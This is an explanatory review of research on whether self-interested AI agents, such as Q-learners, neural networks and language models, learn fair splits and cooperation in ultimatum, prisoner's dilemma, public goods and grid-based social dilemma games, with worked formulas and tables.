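# Do objective functions make AI agents fair and cooperative?

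## Payoffs, objectives and the games used to test them

An objective function is the quantity that a developer trains or instructs an AI agent to maximise. Often it is just the agent's own earnings, such as a pricing program's profit, a game-playing agent's points, or the share of a deal that a negotiating agent secures for its owner. When such agents meet, their interests usually overlap only in part. Economists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have studied whether these agents come to share fairly and cooperate when their objectives contain no term for either. Other researchers add fairness, or the other agents' earnings, to the objective and study what changes.

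Two simple games can test whether agents that have learned only to earn are fair and cooperative. In the first, two agents must divide 10 tokens. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and leaves both with nothing. This tests fairness by showing whether the proposer offers 5 tokens or only 1. In the second, four agents have 10 tokens each and can pay into a common pool. The pool grows and is shared equally among all four, including any who paid nothing. This tests cooperation by showing whether any of them pay in. Tamura and Morita (2024), in *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, had learning agents play a pool game of this sort and varied the number of players. They name electricity competition, limits on carbon dioxide emissions and arms races between nations as real situations in which private and common interests conflict in the same way.

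### Payoff, objective and behaviour

An agent's payoff is the money, tokens or points it receives. Its objective is what its developer has set it to maximise. The objective is self-interested if it is the agent's own payoff alone, but a developer may also add a share of the other player's payoff or a penalty for unequal results. The agent's behaviour is what it then does, such as offering 4 tokens, refusing an offer, contributing to a shared pool or keeping everything.

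*Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) notes that game theorists often call the payoff function a utility function. This usage lets one word mean both what a player gets and what it is trying to achieve. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by treating the numbers in its tables as material payoffs and making no claim about how they relate to utility. We need this distinction to ask what happens when an agent's objective differs from its payoff.

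An agent whose objective includes a bonus for equality can score high on that objective while its payoff stays low, so claims about how much each agent received have to be based on payoffs. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) measures fairness using only individual rewards, whereas some earlier work also counted gifts between agents.

An agent's behaviour alone does not reveal its objective. A proposer that offers 5 of the 10 tokens may have an objective that rewards equality, or it may be maximising its own payoff after finding that this responder refuses anything less. With such a responder, offering 5 leaves the proposer with 5 tokens, while offering 1 leaves it with none.

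Experimental economists separated concern for equality from fear of refusal with the dictator game, in which the proposer decides how much to hand over and the responder cannot refuse. A proposer that only feared refusal should offer less in this game, while one whose objective rewards equality has no reason to. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran both the dictator game and the ultimatum game for real money. The outcomes differed significantly, and they concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. Dictators still give away a little over a quarter of the sum on average, so some concern for the other player seems to remain even when refusal is impossible.

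The same test works for other games and other kinds of player. It checks whether fair or cooperative behaviour continues when it no longer raises the player's payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language models play repeated dilemmas, framed as business competition or joint ventures, in which the ethical strategy openly conflicts with the payoff-maximising one.

### How an agent gets its objective

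Developers usually train an agent on payoffs by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. Choosing what goes into the reward therefore sets the objective.

Q-learning is a simple version of this, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, apply it to two agents that divide a sum again and again, taking turns as proposer. Each agent keeps one table for each role. A row stands for a situation, here what both players did in the previous round. A column stands for an action: a low, an even or a high offer, or the corresponding minimum demand. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that situation. In 99 rounds out of 100 the agent takes the action with the highest estimate; in the remaining one it picks at random, which gives neglected actions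 a chance. After each round it corrects the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much a future payoff counts relative to a present one. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the old estimate for an even offer is 30 tokens. The responder accepts, the proposer keeps 5 tokens, and the best estimate in the new situation is 40. The new estimate is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 40), or 31.1.

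This rule does not include the other player's payoff. The other player affects the agent's estimates only through its actions. When it refuses an offer, the agent receives a payoff of zero, which lowers its estimate for that offer. Agents trained this way still settle on even splits under some settings of α and γ.

A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, can get an objective from its training or its instructions. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it using examples of the answers they want or rewards for better answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses examples to fine-tune models towards either rational or moral preferences. Instructions come in the prompt, where a user writes the rules of a game and perhaps a goal, such as earning as much as possible.

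A language model already has leanings from its training before it receives a prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the rules of 38 games and the history of play, then asked them to choose. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These two models faced different sets of opponents, which may explain part of the gap, but Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. An instruction to maximise payoff therefore fixes a language model's objective less firmly than the reward fixes a Q-learning agent's.

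### The games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some of 10 tokens, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The textbook solution works backwards. A responder that counts only its own tokens prefers 1 to nothing, so it accepts 1, and a proposer that can foresee this offers 1. Many other outcomes are stable in the weaker sense of being Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Schank and Miller (2026) explain in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that an offer exactly matching the responder's minimum can be such an equilibrium. For example, if the responder refuses everything below 5, the proposer's best offer is 5. Theorists discard this outcome because, in a single game, a payoff-maximising responder would not carry out its threat to refuse 4. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't reason this way, so it is not guaranteed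 to end at the lowest offer.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's example, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. The general condition is T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Gächter and colleagues also require 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest total payoff.

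Repeating a game changes the incentives because a partner can respond to defection by defecting in a later round. If the players know the game's length, this threat disappears in the last round, so that round is a natural place to apply the test. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. That looks like cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso leaves open that the model may not have reasoned back from the end of the game. These two models also played only one trial in each condition.

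The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma but lacks the temptation to defect when the other player cooperates. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing, each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. A self-interested agent therefore has good reason to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. When cooperation fails in a stag hunt, the cause may be the agents' expectations rather than their objectives.

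The common pool is the public goods game. Each of N players starts with an endowment E and contributes some amount c. If C is the sum of all contributions, a player's payoff is

E − c + m × C

where m is the return to each player on every token in the pool. The game is a social dilemma when m lies between 1/N and 1. Below 1, a token paid in brings its owner back less than a token. Above 1/N, it brings the group as a whole back more than a token.

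Take four players, 10 tokens each and m = 0.4. A contributed token returns 0.4 to each player and 1.6 to the group. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the possible results are these:

| Players who contribute all 10 | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
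| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

A player who stops contributing gains 6 tokens in every row, and the group's total falls by 6. A lone free-rider gets 22 while the three contributors get 12 each. If all four stop contributing, they finish with 10 each instead of 16.

### What counts as fair

In these games, cooperation concerns the size of the total payoff, while fairness concerns how it is distributed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* treats the two as complementary but often independent. The payoffs in the bottom row of the table are perfectly equal, but everyone is worse off than in the top row.

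The simplest meaning of fairness is an equal split. De Jong and colleagues report that people commonly choose it in the Nash bargaining game, in which players name their claims simultaneously and all get nothing if the claims add up to more than the sum available. A looser meaning is that there are no large gaps between payoffs, which makes fairness a matter of degree. Inequity-averse objectives use this looser meaning by subtracting one penalty from an agent's payoff for earning less than others and another for earning more.

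Fairness can also mean maximising the product of the players' gains, where a gain is what a player gets beyond what it would have had without an agreement. If two players split 10 tokens and would otherwise get nothing, 5 × 5 gives 25, 6 × 4 gives 24 and 9 × 1 gives only 9. The product is zero if any player gains nothing. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses a product of this kind, called Nash social welfare, partly because when it is maximised, no change can help one agent without hurting another. It also penalises inequality less than a rule based only on the worst-off agent. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the worst-off rule as another option, along with a weighted sum in which poorer agents count for more.

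When two players divide a fixed sum and both get nothing if they fail to agree, all these standards select an equal split. They select different outcomes when the options are uneven. Suppose two agents can have either 5 each, or 6 and 9. Requiring equality selects 5 each. Maximising the product of payoffs selects 6 and 9, by 54 to 25, and so does maximising the lower payoff. A standard that penalises gaps could select either, depending on how heavily it weights the difference of 3. In the pool example, payoffs are equal whether everyone contributes or everyone free-rides, so equality doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. The product of gains above the original 10 tokens does, since it is 1,296 if everyone contributes, 96 with one free-rider and zero if nobody contributes.

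### How people play

Researchers often compare AI agents with human players, who depart from the self-interested prediction in all these games. In the meta-analyses of the ultimatum game that Schank and Miller bring together, the mean offer is 41.5% of the sum and the most common offer is half. Fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth of the sum or less. The lowest offer responders will accept averages 27.1%, and they reject about 16% of offers. Schank and Miller find the gap between offers and minimums puzzling, since proposers could exploit it by offering less. However, it makes sense for a proposer who does not know the responder's minimum to leave some margin.

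People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso takes this figure from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues found that rates varied across eight versions of the game, from 28% to 49% among students and from 40% to 64% among online workers. Their most robust finding was that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Players who cared only about their own payoffs would ignore that gain, because defection gives them the higher payoff in every version.

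Affonso cites a mean human contribution of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games. According to *The stability of conditional cooperation*, people in these experiments cooperate more than purely selfish players would, and their cooperation declines with repetition but rarely disappears. A human average over a few rounds is therefore an awkward benchmark for an agent that has trained over many thousands.

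Researchers disagree about why contributions decline. Some argue that fair-minded people give up on selfish partners, others that self-interested people gradually learn that contributing reduces their earnings. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested both explanations on 616 participants in Switzerland, in groups of four with m = 0.4. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among people who saw only their own earnings after each round, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. When asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

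Before the main game, every participant also played one round with computer partners that chose at random and could not benefit. Participants had no reason to contribute, yet 82% did, and the average contribution was 41%. Burton-Chellew and Guérin attribute this to confusion about the payoffs. Testing whether a behaviour continues after its payoff is removed therefore works only if players understand that the payoff is gone. A learning agent can also fail to meet this condition. If it learned to offer half because responders refused anything less, it may keep offering half after refusal becomes impossible, because its estimates still come from the old game. An experimenter has to let it learn under the new rules before inferring its objective from its offers.

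## Fair splits learned by payoff maximisers in bargaining games

The textbook prediction for a single ultimatum game is that the proposer makes a minimal offer and the responder accepts it. This assumes that the proposer knows what the responder will do. A learning agent does not know this at first and has to discover which offers the responder will reject.

Suppose the smallest offer the responder will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 tokens. An offer of 1 succeeds one time in ten and leaves the proposer with 9, so it earns 0.9 tokens on average. An offer of 5 succeeds half the time and earns 2.5 on average, more than any other offer. *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (2020) contains this calculation and shows that the responder's best minimum is still zero. An even offer can therefore be the most profitable against unknown responders,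 but only until responders learn to accept less.

In the ultimatum game, responders may be slow to learn to accept low offers, because they lose little by refusing. A responder that turns down 1 token out of 10 loses 1, while the proposer loses 9. If agents adjust in proportion to what they gain or lose, proposers will abandon low offers faster than responders learn to take them. Roth and Erev studied simple reinforcement learners of this kind in 1995 and, according to Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, showed that fair behaviour can emerge and stabilise in pairs that play the game repeatedly.

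Gale, Binmore and Samuelson made a related argument in the same year, in *Learning to Be Imperfect*. They added constant random errors to the learning process and argued that responders would make more of them than proposers, since responders have less at stake. When responders made more errors, learning readily led to Nash equilibria in which proposers offered more than the minimum. Players do not have to value fairness, or even plan ahead, in either account.

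### Even splits between two Q-learning agents

A responder that does plan ahead has another reason to refuse, because refusing now may bring better offers later. The Q-learning experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows this. With the sum restated as 10 tokens, the proposer can offer 3, 5 or 8, and the responder chooses the minimum it will accept from the same three numbers without seeing the offer. Three offers and three minimums make nine combinations, so each of an agent's two tables has nine rows of three estimates, or 27 in total.

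The estimates start at random values, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds, recorded the next thousand, and averaged the results of 100 such runs. Most play ended with an offer of 5 and a minimum of 5. Nearly all the rest ended with an offer of 3 and a minimum of 3, and offers of 8 almost disappeared.

The agents reach the fair split in two phases. In the first, which lasts roughly 60,000 rounds, the combinations that produce no deal disappear. Responders first give up the minimum of 8, because it blocks most deals. Proposers then stop offering 8, because it gains them nothing over an offer of 5. An offer of 3 against a minimum of 5 leaves both agents with zero, so that combination disappears too. The three remaining combinations are an offer of 5 with a minimum of 5, an offer of 3 with a minimum of 3, and an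 offer of 5 with a minimum of 3.

In the second phase, agents abandon the combination in which the proposer offers 5 and the responder demands only 3. The responder receives 5 whether its minimum is 3 or 5, so it gains nothing by demanding more. The proposer eventually tries offering 3, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 7 instead of 5. The responder now receives 3 per round, and at some point it tries a minimum of 5, which makes the deal fail. If the proposer then offers 5, both agents earn steadily and the even split becomes permanent. If the proposer keeps offering 3, the responder goes back to accepting it and the unequal split becomes permanent. Some early pairs also move from even to unequal splits when a responder lowers its minimum by chance and the proposer then lowers its offer.

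Once a pair of agents has settled into a pattern of play, random moves rarely change it. Most pairs split evenly almost all the time and the rest almost never do, so the reported share of fair play mostly reflects how many pairs settled on even splits.

The update rule explains why pairs get stuck. A proposer that has settled on offering 3 keeps 7 per round, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its estimate for that offer approaches 7 / (1 − 0.9), or 70 tokens. Its estimate for moving to an even split is 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50. After one refusal, the estimate for the low offer becomes

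0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 67.5

This is still well above 50, so the proposer keeps offering 3. According to a formula that Zheng and colleagues derive, a single refusal would change the offer only if the learning rate were above 0.8. Responders have a better chance of changing the offer early on, before the proposer's estimates have settled.

### When refusing pays

A rough calculation shows when a responder should hold out. If it accepts 3 tokens in every round, its discounted total is 3 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it refuses once and receives 5 in every later round, its total is 5γ / (1 − γ). Refusing is better when 5γ > 3, or γ > 0.6. More generally, refusing is better when the low offer is below 5γ.

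The calculation assumes that one refusal is enough to change the proposer's offer, which is often false. The simulations still roughly match its results. Zheng and colleagues found even and unequal splits about equally common at a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12. At a discount factor of 0.9, the calculation puts the break-even point at a low offer of 4.5 tokens, and they again found the two splits about equally common at that offer. Some of this agreement may be luck.

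Unequal splits survive more often when the low offer is closer to an even split. Almost all play ends in even splits when the low offer is 1 token, compared with around 80% when it is 2.5 and about half when it is 4.5. A responder that refuses 1 token gives up 1 to gain 4 in each later round, whereas one that refuses 4.5 gives up 4.5 to gain only 0.5 in each later round.

Zheng and colleagues compare this pattern with human responders, who often reject offers below 20% of the sum. The comparison is loose because each simulated game contains only one low offer, so no agent has to treat an offer of 1 differently from an offer of 4.

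The learning settings matter as well. Zheng and colleagues examined four combinations in detail, with a low offer of 3 and random moves in one round out of ten:

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Where play ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly 5 offered and 5 demanded, otherwise 3 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 offered and 3 demanded |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable, with even splits, low splits, and offers of 5 to responders that demand only 3 |
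| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers offer 3, 5 or 8 almost at random |

A discount factor of 0.1 gives future offers so little weight that a responder has no reason to give up 3 tokens now. With a learning rate of 0.9, each new round replaces most of what the agent had learned about that choice, so a refusal has little lasting effect on the proposer.

### What repetition and memory contribute

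Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising accumulated reward is enough for fairness to emerge, without outside factors such as reputation or population structure. The agents' objective does contain only their own payoff, but refusal is profitable in this experiment because the same partner returns in the next round and its behaviour depends on what happened before. The experimenters chose these conditions, and an agent with the same objective could behave quite differently without them.

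An early experiment shows how much memory can matter. Zhong, Kimbrough and Wu (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two learning agents divide 63 units over hundreds of rounds. Each agent kept a running average of what every action had earned and usually chose the action with the highest average. Neither could base its choice on the previous round. Offers settled at various values below 10, and the responder almost always accepted.

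Zhong and colleagues then let both agents respond to the previous round. Within 2,000 rounds, offers settled at 55 or 56, apparently out of 100. But they also programmed the responder to treat any offer it accepted as its minimum for the next round, so it would refuse anything lower. Part of the increase came from this fixed rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory alone would have raised offers.

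Agents can also lose their leverage when they keep changing partners. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) placed learners on a network, where they played randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent used a single number from 0 to 10 as both its offer and the least it would accept. It did not remember individual partners or the previous round. Half of the agents started by offering about 4.5 and the other half close to nothing. When all of them were learning, they ended up offering and accepting about 0.01.

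De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that part of that collapse is an artefact of their learning rule, which moves agents downwards more easily than upwards. Two agents that try to match each other also tend to pull each other towards zero. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that selfish learners without lasting partners will always fall to the minimum.

When a third of the population always offered 4.5 and refused anything lower, the learners still averaged only about 2. They moved up to about 4.5 when agents could drop a neighbour whose offers fell short of their own minimum and link to someone else. Losing a partner penalised low offers more than occasional refusals had.

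Reputation can do the same between strangers. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) summarises the simplest version of a simulation by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in which successful strategies spread through a population. Players could make a low offer or a fair one, and could accept anything or insist on a fair offer. Making low offers and accepting anything took over when nobody knew anyone's history. When proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted before, fair play took over, because a record of refusing low offers attracted better ones.

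In all these cases, a low offer reduces the proposer's payoff because partners meet again, links can be lost or past behaviour is known, so the objective can stay purely self-interested. It is less clear how much of human fairness this explains. Bargaining leverage cannot explain why proposers give money away in the dictator game. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that other models of learning may reproduce the same human behaviour.

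The main version of the original experiment is harder to interpret because the agents swap roles every round. A pair that always splits 7–3 gives each agent an average of 5 tokens per round, the same as an even split, so neither agent gains over time by changing a low split to an even one. They still push for an even split because each table covers a single role, and its estimates are based on future payoffs in that role.

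The runs in which each agent keeps one role throughout are therefore better evidence of leverage, since a responder who keeps getting 3 tokens really is worse off. Zheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in those runs. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed roles, and about 85% of its splits are even before it adds a fairness reward. Fair play also exceeded 80% among 50 agents arranged in a line, where each agent played its two nearest neighbours and used a separate pair of tables for each neighbour.

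### Why the split is even

The responder's leverage explains why it gets more than 3 tokens, but not why it gets exactly 5. The possible offers are 3, 5 and 8, so 5 is the next offer above 3. If the middle offer were 6, the responder would have the same reason to refuse 3 and hold out for 6, since the proposer would still prefer 4 tokens to none.

Zheng and colleagues varied the high offer, which gives a partial test. Responders rarely demanded the high offer, even when it was only a little above 5. The first phase of learning offers a simpler explanation for this than something special about the even split. While proposers still choose at random, a minimum of 5 succeeds against two of the three offers and the highest minimum against only one, so responders give up the highest minimum before it can influence proposers. The even split was also the middle option in every version, so the experiment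 cannot separate a tendency towards equality from a tendency towards the middle.

Studies that give agents finer choices have mixed results. A review by Zheng and colleagues describes Q-learning agents on a two-dimensional grid that raise, lower or keep their current offer and minimum. These agents played more fairly than agents that copied successful neighbours, and again did best with slow forgetting and a high discount factor. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (Szolnoki, 2012) modelled agents that copy their neighbours and found the fairest results when they could choose from a continuous range of strategies. De Jong and colleagues' learners also had a continuous range, but they ended near zero. The number of available offers does not seem to determine the outcome by itself, though these studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

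Chang tested neural networks that could make any offer. One network made offers and another decided whether to accept them. They bargained over three issues at once, and a deal lost 5% of its value with each round of bargaining. At first the accepting network took almost any offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let some negotiations fail, and both networks' rewards fell sharply. The offering network then conceded more.

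Chang calls this a non-credible threat because a perfectly rational player would not carry it out in a single game. A trained network can carry it out because it has learned to refuse, and the offering network has to adapt. In this experiment, the game is repeated during training, where failed deals change the offers in later negotiations. Chang describes the resulting offers as fairer, which is a weaker finding than an even split.

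### Unequal bargaining power

If fairness comes from leverage, it should weaken when one side has more leverage than the other. Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model shows this for perfectly rational players. They take turns proposing how to divide a single sum, and each refusal makes the eventual deal worth less to both. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the solution. The player who proposes first receives the share

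(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other player's. If both are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 5.3 of 10 tokens. If the other player's discount factor falls to 0.5, the first proposer gets about 9.1. Neither player cares about equality in either case. The split is close to even only when both can afford to wait equally long.

Zheng and colleagues gave both agents the same learning rate and discount factor, so they did not test how much a patient proposer would extract from an impatient responder. This matters because one side in a real negotiation may have more time, money or alternatives than the other.

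Patience doesn't always help the responder, either. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) modelled evolving populations in which players offer or demand either half the sum or almost nothing. In a single game, only low offers paired with low demands were stable. Repeated play allowed some fair pairs to survive. In one such pair, the offerer gives whatever the responder last demanded, and the responder always demands half. This pair could resist players that always offered and demanded little, but not every mixture of stingy and compliant players.

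In these populations, fairness became less common as games grew longer, whereas Zheng and colleagues found more of it when agents gave the future more weight. Longer games favour whichever side can hold out, so the effect on fairness depends on which side that is. In this model it is often the offerer. Some accepters demand half in the first round and then demand only what they were last offered. An offerer that insists on keeping 95% gets nothing from such an accepter in the first round, then 95% in every later round. Splitting evenly would earn 50% each time, so holding out is more profitable if the chance of another round is above 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53%. Mandal and colleagues found that fair play dropped abruptly at this point in large populations.

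Even agents with equal abilities can learn an unequal split. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) studies a bargaining game with a fixed number of rounds and identifies conditions under which a learning algorithm converges to an unequal Nash equilibrium. The inequality comes from the history of play rather than from biased training data. Under some conditions the algorithm also has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An agent that cares only about its payoff may therefore have good reason to use it. Once both agents have settled, the one with the smaller share can't do better by changing its strategy alone.

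## Cooperation learned by payoff maximisers in social dilemmas

A responder in a repeated ultimatum game can make low offers unprofitable by refusing them. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have similar leverage, because each can answer a defection by defecting in later rounds. Suppose defecting alone pays 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0, and the game has no known last round. One player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates gets a discounted total of 3 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A partner that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

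3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), which here is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

A patient agent that counts only its own payoff can therefore have good reason to cooperate, but patience doesn't guarantee that it will. If its partner always defects, cooperating earns it 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the partner does later. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so two patient agents could end up either cooperating or defecting, depending on how they learn.

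### Strategies that Q-learners can settle on

A Q-learner can respond to defection only if it has some record of it. In the standard set-up, each agent sees what both players did in the previous round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three strategies that can be stable when both agents use them:

| Previous round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
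|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Grim trigger is the threat of permanent defection, and random exploration easily sets it off. If each agent departs from its strategy in one round out of 200, one of them will break mutual cooperation about once every 100 rounds. Cooperation resumes only when both agents cooperate by chance in the same round, which happens about once every 40,000 rounds.

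Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. A stray defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both agents cooperate again. With these payoffs, that punishment is too mild to deter defection. An agent that defects gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), so if it discounts future payoffs at all, the gain outweighs the loss and the strategy is not stable. If the payoff for defecting alone were 4, the gain would be only 1, and the strategy would be stable at any discount factor above 0.5, provided the agents explored little enough. A modest change in the payoffs can therefore determine whether selfish learners have a robust way to cooperate.

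Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not on the list. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a learner facing tit-for-tat does better by switching to another strategy. After a stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, so each receives 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. A patient agent earns more by forgiving the defection and collecting 3 every round, so it drifts towards unconditional cooperation. An impatient agent does better by always defecting.

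### How learners leave mutual defection

Agents do not always learn win-stay, lose-shift, even when it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how often they do, using a close relative of Q-learning and discount factors near 1. They first removed chance from learning, so that every update used the exact average result of an action. At most 40–50% of pairs starting from random estimates reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both small.

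Barfuss and Meylahn then let agents learn from a limited sample of rounds, as real learners must. The share rose to more than 80%, and under many settings it came close to 100%. Sampling errors sometimes push a pair out of its current strategy. They suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is harder to leave than the other two strategies, so more pairs end up using it over time. They did not prove this, but Geng and colleagues found a related pattern in the stag hunt, where pairs that learned from smaller samples escaped mutual defection sooner.

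In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, too much exploration destroyed cooperation and too little slowed learning. Agents that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, while those that learned from batches of a few thousand rounds needed about 100,000. Two agents that meet in the real world may never play that many rounds.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can get from permanent defection to cooperation. In their proof, one table of estimates controls both players, so the agent always plays an exact copy of itself. Here is an example with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9:

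1. The agent starts by defecting in every situation. After mutual defection, its estimate is 16 for defecting again and 15 for cooperating. Mutual defection pays 1 per round, so the first estimate falls towards 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10.
2. When that estimate drops below 15, the agent tries cooperating after mutual defection. Its copy does the same, and both receive 3. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so play alternates between the two outcomes.
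3. After mutual cooperation, the agent's estimate is 26 for defecting and 25 for cooperating. The estimate for defecting now falls towards 19.5, which is what alternating is worth. Once it drops below 25, the agent keeps cooperating and has arrived at win-stay, lose-shift.

The result depends on the starting estimates, because the agent would have had no reason to try cooperating after mutual defection if its initial estimate for doing so had been below 10. The proof also requires a small learning rate and little exploration, and the simulations produced no cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation, because two separate learners would not change their behaviour at the same moment. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents learned separately and still mostly cooperated, so self-play seems to matter more for the proof than for whether agents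 cooperate.

Some apparent cooperation comes from poor estimates of what each action earns. Geng and colleagues studied agents without memory in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up c so that its partner gains b. Defecting always earns more here, since the partner cannot respond. But agents that started with optimistic estimates could end up cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate was below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 when c is 1 and b is 4. These agents defected too rarely to learn the true value of defecting. With more exploration, this cooperation disappeared.

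Two cooperating learners may also earn unequal payoffs. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a study that varied the learning rate and the discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was highest, and payoffs were nearly equal, when agents forgot slowly (a low learning rate) and gave future rewards a large weight (a high discount factor). Large payoff gaps between the two players appeared at the edges of this parameter range, where cooperation gave way to defection.

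### Dilemmas with many steps

Cooperating is a single move in the games so far, but outside the laboratory it usually takes a series of actions that an agent has to learn, such as leaving enough fish in a lake. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two games of this kind on a grid for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Each agent used a small neural network to estimate the value of its actions from an image of its surroundings, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

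In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed the other agent for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. Scarcity led these selfish learners into conflict, although both could have collected apples without firing.

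In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often as the bonus for a joint capture grew.

More patient agents defected more in both games, the opposite of what the repeated prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Leibo and colleagues think defection in Gathering works like an investment, because an agent spends time aiming now and collects more apples later. The threshold of 0.5 also assumes a partner that answers defection with lasting punishment, which Gathering does not guarantee.

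Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game.

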